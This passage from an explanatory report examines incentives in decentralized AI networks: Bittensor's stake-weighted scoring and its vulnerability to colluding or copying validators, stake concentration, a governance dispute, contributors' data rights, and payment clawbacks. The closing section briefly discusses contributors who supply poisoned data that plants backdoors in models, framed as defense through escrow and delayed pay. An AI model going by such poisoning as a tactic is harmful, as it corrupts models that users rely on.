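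If the deposit is in tokens, a fall in their price also weakens the deterrent. A $60 deposit covers the original example, but after a 15% fall it is worth $51 and cheating is profitable again. The requester can ask for a larger deposit to allow for such falls, but that excludes more people. Sapien has since stopped requiring collateral on every project and now concentrates on work that needs highly skilled validators.

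### How Bittensor turns stake into votes

Someone also has to decide whose work deserves a reward. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* argues that this is harder for AI than for many other services. A network that sells storage can prove that a computer still holds a file, but no comparable proof shows that a piece of writing is good. Bittensor therefore asks validators for their opinions and weights each opinion by the validator's stake. A validator with a large stake has the most to lose if the network's reputation suffers. Opening more accounts doesn't help a cheat, because dividing 1,000 tokens among ten accounts leaves the total at 1,000.

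On each Bittensor subnet, miners (the contributors who do the work) receive 41% of the new tokens, validators receive 41%, and the subnet's owner receives 18%. Suppose three validators divide their scores between two miners, Dan and Eva, and the third validator is secretly working with Dan.

| Validator | Stake | Score for Dan | Score for Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 35% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
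| Third | 25% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For each miner, the program finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake all met or exceeded. For Dan this is 0.3, because the second and third validators gave him at least that much and hold 60% of the stake. For Eva it is 0.7. The program cuts every higher score down to this limit, multiplies each score by the validator's stake and adds up the results. Dan gets 0.26 and Eva 0.55, so he earns 32% of the miners' tokens. He would have earned 41% without the limit, and 24% if the third validator had honestly given him 0.25.

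The validators' pay depends on their stake, how well the miners they favoured do, and whether they scored anyone above the limit. A running average of past scores keeps sudden changes from having much effect.

Now suppose the third validator has 51% of the stake, the first 29% and the second 20%. The limit becomes 0.9 for Dan and 0.1 for Eva, and Dan earns 85% of the tokens. The rule now treats the honest validators as the ones who overrated somebody, and it can also cut their pay. The system's protection depends on honest validators holding most of the stake.

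Honest participants who hold most of the stake can still lose some of it to colluders if they don't produce enough of the useful work. Bittensor's designers simulated networks in which honest participants held 60% of the stake and a colluding minority scored itself as highly as it liked. When the validators on each side scored miners consistently, the honest side had to produce 60% of the useful work to keep its share of the stake. When their scores varied by 40% of the average, it had to produce 73%, because dishonest scores are harder to distinguish from honest ones when honest validators disagree.

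### Validators who copy

Evaluating miners takes computing power, and the scores are public, so validators can copy them instead of doing the work. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that many large copiers went further and calculated the stake-weighted median of everyone's scores. The payment rule favours validators who are close to that median, so the copiers earned more per token than any single honest validator. Every scheme that pays for plain agreement has this weakness. Copying also weakens the check on miners, because if nine of ten validators copy the tenth, a miner only has to fool the tenth.

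To deter copying, Bittensor can encrypt validators' scores for one or more scoring periods of about 72 minutes, so that copiers see only old ones. Validators used to reveal their own scores, and some could wait to see others' before deciding whether to reveal theirs. The scores now unlock automatically. But Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* says the feature is off by default and works only if miners' performance changes during the delay, because otherwise the old scores are still good enough to copy.

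*Weight Copying in Bittensor* measured this with past data from 30 subnets, adding a simulated copier with 5% of the stake. With a long enough delay, up to about a day, the copier earned less per token than the median validator on 20 subnets. No tested delay achieved this on the other ten. On all 30, the copier still did at least as well as it would have by handing its tokens to another validator for a share of the proceeds.

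On most of the 20 subnets, a delay of more than six hours brought little extra benefit. The delay also slows recognition of new miners, who can lose their places before anyone sees their scores. Subnet owners can protect newcomers for longer, but that also protects bad ones. For work without a verifiable answer, the paper recommends peer prediction, including the correlated agreement mechanism.

### How concentrated the votes are

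For their 2025 analysis *Bittensor Protocol*, Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun of FLock.io, which runs a competing platform, collected 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and earned about 24% of the rewards. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. On such a subnet with 1,000 wallets, nine or fewer could therefore do what the third validator did for Dan.

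Treating each wallet as one person can make ownership look less or more concentrated than it is. One person may own several wallets, and a validator's wallet may hold tokens that many people have entrusted to it. But those people have handed over their votes along with their tokens, so the validator does have the voting power of all the tokens in its wallet.

Validators' rewards followed their stake closely, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. This is expected because the formula multiplies by stake. A miner's own stake doesn't enter the formula for their pay, yet miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake and only 0.10 to 0.30 with performance. Lui and Sun conclude that stake drives earnings, but successful miners may also leave their earnings in the network, in which case the earnings would explain the stake.

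The study's measure of performance is also weak. Validators score the miners' performance, and a validator's own score is its agreement with other validators. Neither score shows whether the work was good, so the study can't establish how well Bittensor rewards quality.

Lui and Sun recalculated past rewards under three changes. Making the split of rewards between miners and validators depend on performance raised the correlation between miners' performance and pay by up to 0.04. A bonus for high scores raised it by 0.009. Mixing the performance score directly into miners' rankings could raise it by 0.36, but nearly eliminated the link between stake and reward, which gives people a reason to hold the token. The calculations assume that people would have behaved the same way under the new rules.

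To make a takeover harder, the researchers propose ignoring the part of any wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. A majority would then require about 20% of wallets instead of 1% or 2%. They estimate the cost to the largest holders at 22%. Gentler formulas, such as counting the square root of each stake, made a takeover only two or three times harder.

All of these rules give large holders a reason to split their tokens across several wallets. Under the square-root rule, 10,000 tokens count as 100 votes in one wallet but 1,000 votes if split evenly across a hundred. A cap has the same flaw, because tokens above the limit count again once their owner moves them to a new wallet. Without a way to identify who owns each wallet, a network has to reward either wealth or fake accounts.

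Bittensor limits who can vote. An older version of its guide required validators to have a stake weight of at least 1,000 and rank among the subnet's 64 largest. Each TAO added 0.18 to a validator's stake weight, so a validator using only TAO needed about 5,556 of them, worth $1.9 million at the March 2026 price. The subnet's own tokens counted in full and could be much cheaper, and validators could also use other people's tokens. These requirements make it harder to split a stake, but they also keep out knowledgeable reviewers with no money.

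The records in Lui and Sun's study stop on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the figures may no longer hold.

### Covenant AI's departure

The argument over who controls Bittensor became public in April 2026. Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, called the network's promise that nobody controlled it a lie (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). He accused Steeves of suspending new tokens for Covenant AI's subnets, removing the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, retiring its infrastructure without agreement, and selling tokens to pressure it. Both men had worked on Gauntlet with Lidin and colleagues.

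Steeves denied it the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he says he has no power to suspend anyone's tokens. He had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's subnets because, he said, they weren't running. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism in a discussion channel. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the people who can change the network's software. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations.

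The two accounts of the tokens are partly compatible. On Bittensor, the number of new tokens a subnet receives depends on how much people invest in it, and Steeves acknowledged that his sales had changed that number, as any holder's sales would. A large investor can therefore reduce a project's income without any special powers. It is still unclear whether Steeves meant to punish Covenant AI and how much his sales cost it.

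Dare was right that a very small group controls Bittensor's rules. Bittensor's *Governance* says that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control changes to the blockchain, and that token holders have no vote on those changes. The Senate, an earlier body of large stakeholders, no longer exists. Blockworks' *Token Transparency* adds that two of the three key holders must approve a change, and that the foundation has not disclosed who the key holders are. It also reports that a separate body, the Rao Foundation, runs the computers that maintain the blockchain. The documents don't show that Steeves directs this group. He stepped down as the Opentensor Foundation's chief executive in February 2026, two months before the dispute, and a September press release from Bittensor Commons (2026) names Etienne Leroy as a director.

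Stake on Bittensor therefore gives holders influence over who gets paid, but not over the rules for paying them. The system proposed in Bittensor's *Governance Plan* would change this somewhat. The three key holders would vote first on proposals from a group of up to 20 approved members. If two of the three agreed, the change would go ahead unless 51% of a group of up to 32 reviewers voted against it within one or two days. Half of the reviewers' seats would go to the largest eligible stakeholders and half to owners of leading subnets. The system was not in use by mid-2026, and Steeves's published target for full decentralisation is around December 2027.

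### What contributors own

A company share gives its holder legal rights, such as a claim on dividends, while a token gives only what its rules provide. Blockworks reports that Bittensor's on-chain governance owns no intellectual property, and that the Opentensor Foundation and Yuma Rao hold the copyright in the network's code and let anyone use it under an open licence. The people who trained Covenant-72B can sell the TAO tokens they earned, but the tokens give them no income from the model.

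People who sell data may keep even less. A contract can transfer the copyright to the requester, or leave it with the contributor and grant the requester a licence. If the licence is perpetual and irrevocable, the contributor can't withdraw the data, and if it allows sublicensing, the requester can pass the data on to others. Under such a licence, the contributor still owns the copyright but has lost most of the power to bargain with it. A rater who clicks on the better of two answers probably has no copyright, because a click involves too little creative work. Their rights therefore depend almost entirely on the contract.

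Requesters have reason to want irrevocable licences, because they can delete a file from a dataset but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. Privacy law may give people a right to have personal data erased whatever the licence says. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* argues that payment systems will therefore have to work with machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. A contributor with a continuing share who withdraws their data would presumably have to give up the share.

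Many contributors are better off with cash. A $50 fee is certain, whereas a 0.01% share of a model is worth $50 only if the model is worth $500,000 and someone is willing to buy the share. The fairness argument for sharing the value doesn't depend on whether a share makes people more honest, and it is strongest when a model becomes far more valuable than anyone expected.

### Taking back pay for poisoned data

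A requester can easily refuse payment while it still has the money. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* proposes that the model's users put their fees in escrow before each round. If the round fails its safety checks, the users get their money back and the contributors earn nothing. One saboteur can therefore cost every honest contributor a round's pay. The committee that runs the process gets its fee only for accepted rounds, which the paper says will encourage good models. This could also encourage the committee to accept bad models if its members have any say in the decision.

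A backdoor discovered months later is harder to deal with. Suppose a contributor earned $10,000 in tokens for the poisoned data and has sold $6,000 of them. The network could cancel the remaining $4,000, but cancelling the tokens already sold would punish buyers who did nothing wrong. Recovering the $6,000 from the seller would require going to court with a name and address, which an open network may not have. Tokens that can't be transferred avoid this problem, since the person who earned them still holds them.

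The requester would also need a record of who supplied each example, and a rule for contributors who passed on poisoned data without knowing it. Someone who collects public web pages could include a poisoned one in good faith. It is reasonable to take back the payment for that page, because the page was worth nothing, but not to confiscate everything the person has earned.

Delaying part of the payment is more practical than trying to recover it later. Suppose the requester holds back 20% of each $10 payment for six months. A contributor who does 30 tasks a week would build up $1,560 in withheld pay, and even a 0.5% chance of losing it all would outweigh the $6.75 saved by cheating on one task. Contributors don't need savings to build up this deposit, but it does little to deter new contributors, who have nothing withheld yet, or someone offered a $10,000 bribe.

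Withholding pay also gives the requester a reason to find fault, because the requester keeps the money whenever it accuses someone. An independent reviewer could decide disputed cases, and forfeited pay could go to a third party so that the requester gains nothing from a false accusation.
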